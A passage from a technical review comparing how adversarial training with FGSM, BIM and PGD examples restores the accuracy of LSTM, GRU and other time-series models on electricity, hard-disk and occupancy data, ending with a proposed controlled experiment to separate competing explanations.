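| Data | Training examples | Clean RMSE, before | Clean RMSE, after | Attacked RMSE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | FGSM | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.085 |
| Electricity | BIM | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.095 |
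| Hard disks | FGSM | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| Hard disks | BIM | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

BIM did more damage than FGSM on both datasets, but after retraining it left the larger error only on the electricity dataset. A stronger attack is therefore not always harder to recover from. Krishan and colleagues suggest that BIM's more varied examples help a model recognise noisy outliers, which is almost the opposite of Galib and Bashyal's explanation for PGD.

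On the hard-disk data, retraining reduced the clean error by 71% with FGSM examples and by 82% with BIM examples. Most of the apparent recovery may therefore come from the model forecasting better in general, which additional training on clean data might also have achieved.

Vignes, Sri Harini and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven cybersecurity framework for anomaly detection in power systems*, trained an LSTM to detect attacks on an electricity grid. FGSM with ε = 0.02 lowered its accuracy from 99.80% to 95.15%, and adversarial training raised it to 99.39%, recovering 91% of the loss. The test set had only 495 samples, so the model made about 24 errors under attack before retraining and three afterwards.

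They also report that the detector withstood PGD, but the figures do not support this. Accuracy is the same on clean and attacked data at every budget: 91.2% at ε = 0.02, 90.1% at 0.05 and 85.1% at 0.10. Either PGD changed no results, or the table repeats the same figures. Clean accuracy should also not depend on ε unless Vignes and colleagues trained a separate model for each budget.

Chaudhari and colleagues generated new adversarial examples throughout training, which is closer to the min-max problem. They found that training on their iterative attack gave consistently better results than training on FGSM, but they report figures only for the iterative version. Their iterative attack was BIM, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of random starts.

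The benefit depended heavily on the dataset. On Building59, the LSTM's accuracy under attack rose from 37.07% to 49.08%, recovering 43% of its lost accuracy, and the GRU's rose from 39.42% to 56.74%, recovering 68%. On Room Occupancy, the GRU recovered 94% of its lost accuracy, but the LSTM's accuracy under attack fell from 96.85% to 92.66%.

On UCI Occupancy, the retrained LSTM reached 97.59% accuracy under attack, compared with the original model's 88.48% on clean data. The retrained GRU, CNN and transformer also exceeded their original clean accuracy. Label leaking could explain this, but so could a general improvement from training on more varied data. Chaudhari and colleagues do not report the retrained models' clean accuracy, so we cannot separate the two effects from their figures.

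### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A fair test would retrain copies of one model, each on a different attack, with the same perturbation budget and number of weight updates. For PGD, the steps should add up to at least 2ε. One more copy should train only on clean data, to measure how much of the recovery comes from extra training, and another on data with random noise added within the same budget.

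The next step is to test every retrained model on clean data and on all three attacks, using both fixed and fresh examples. Changing one setting at a time would then distinguish the explanations:

| Possible reason for poor recovery from PGD | Change to make | Expected result if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | Start PGD from the clean input | Recovery rises to BIM's level |
| Restarts | Use one start instead of several | Recovery from PGD rises |
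| Short reach | Take more steps | Recovery from PGD approaches recovery from FGSM |
| FGSM examples are easy to learn | Attack the FGSM-trained model afresh | FGSM's advantage shrinks or disappears |
| Different training settings | Use equal budgets for training and testing | The gap between the attacks closes |

Eye State is the best dataset to start with because it had the largest gap. The experiment should also repeat each retraining with several random seeds, because the differences in RMSE between attacks on the weather datasets were often only 0.01 to 0.03, and a single retraining might not reproduce them.
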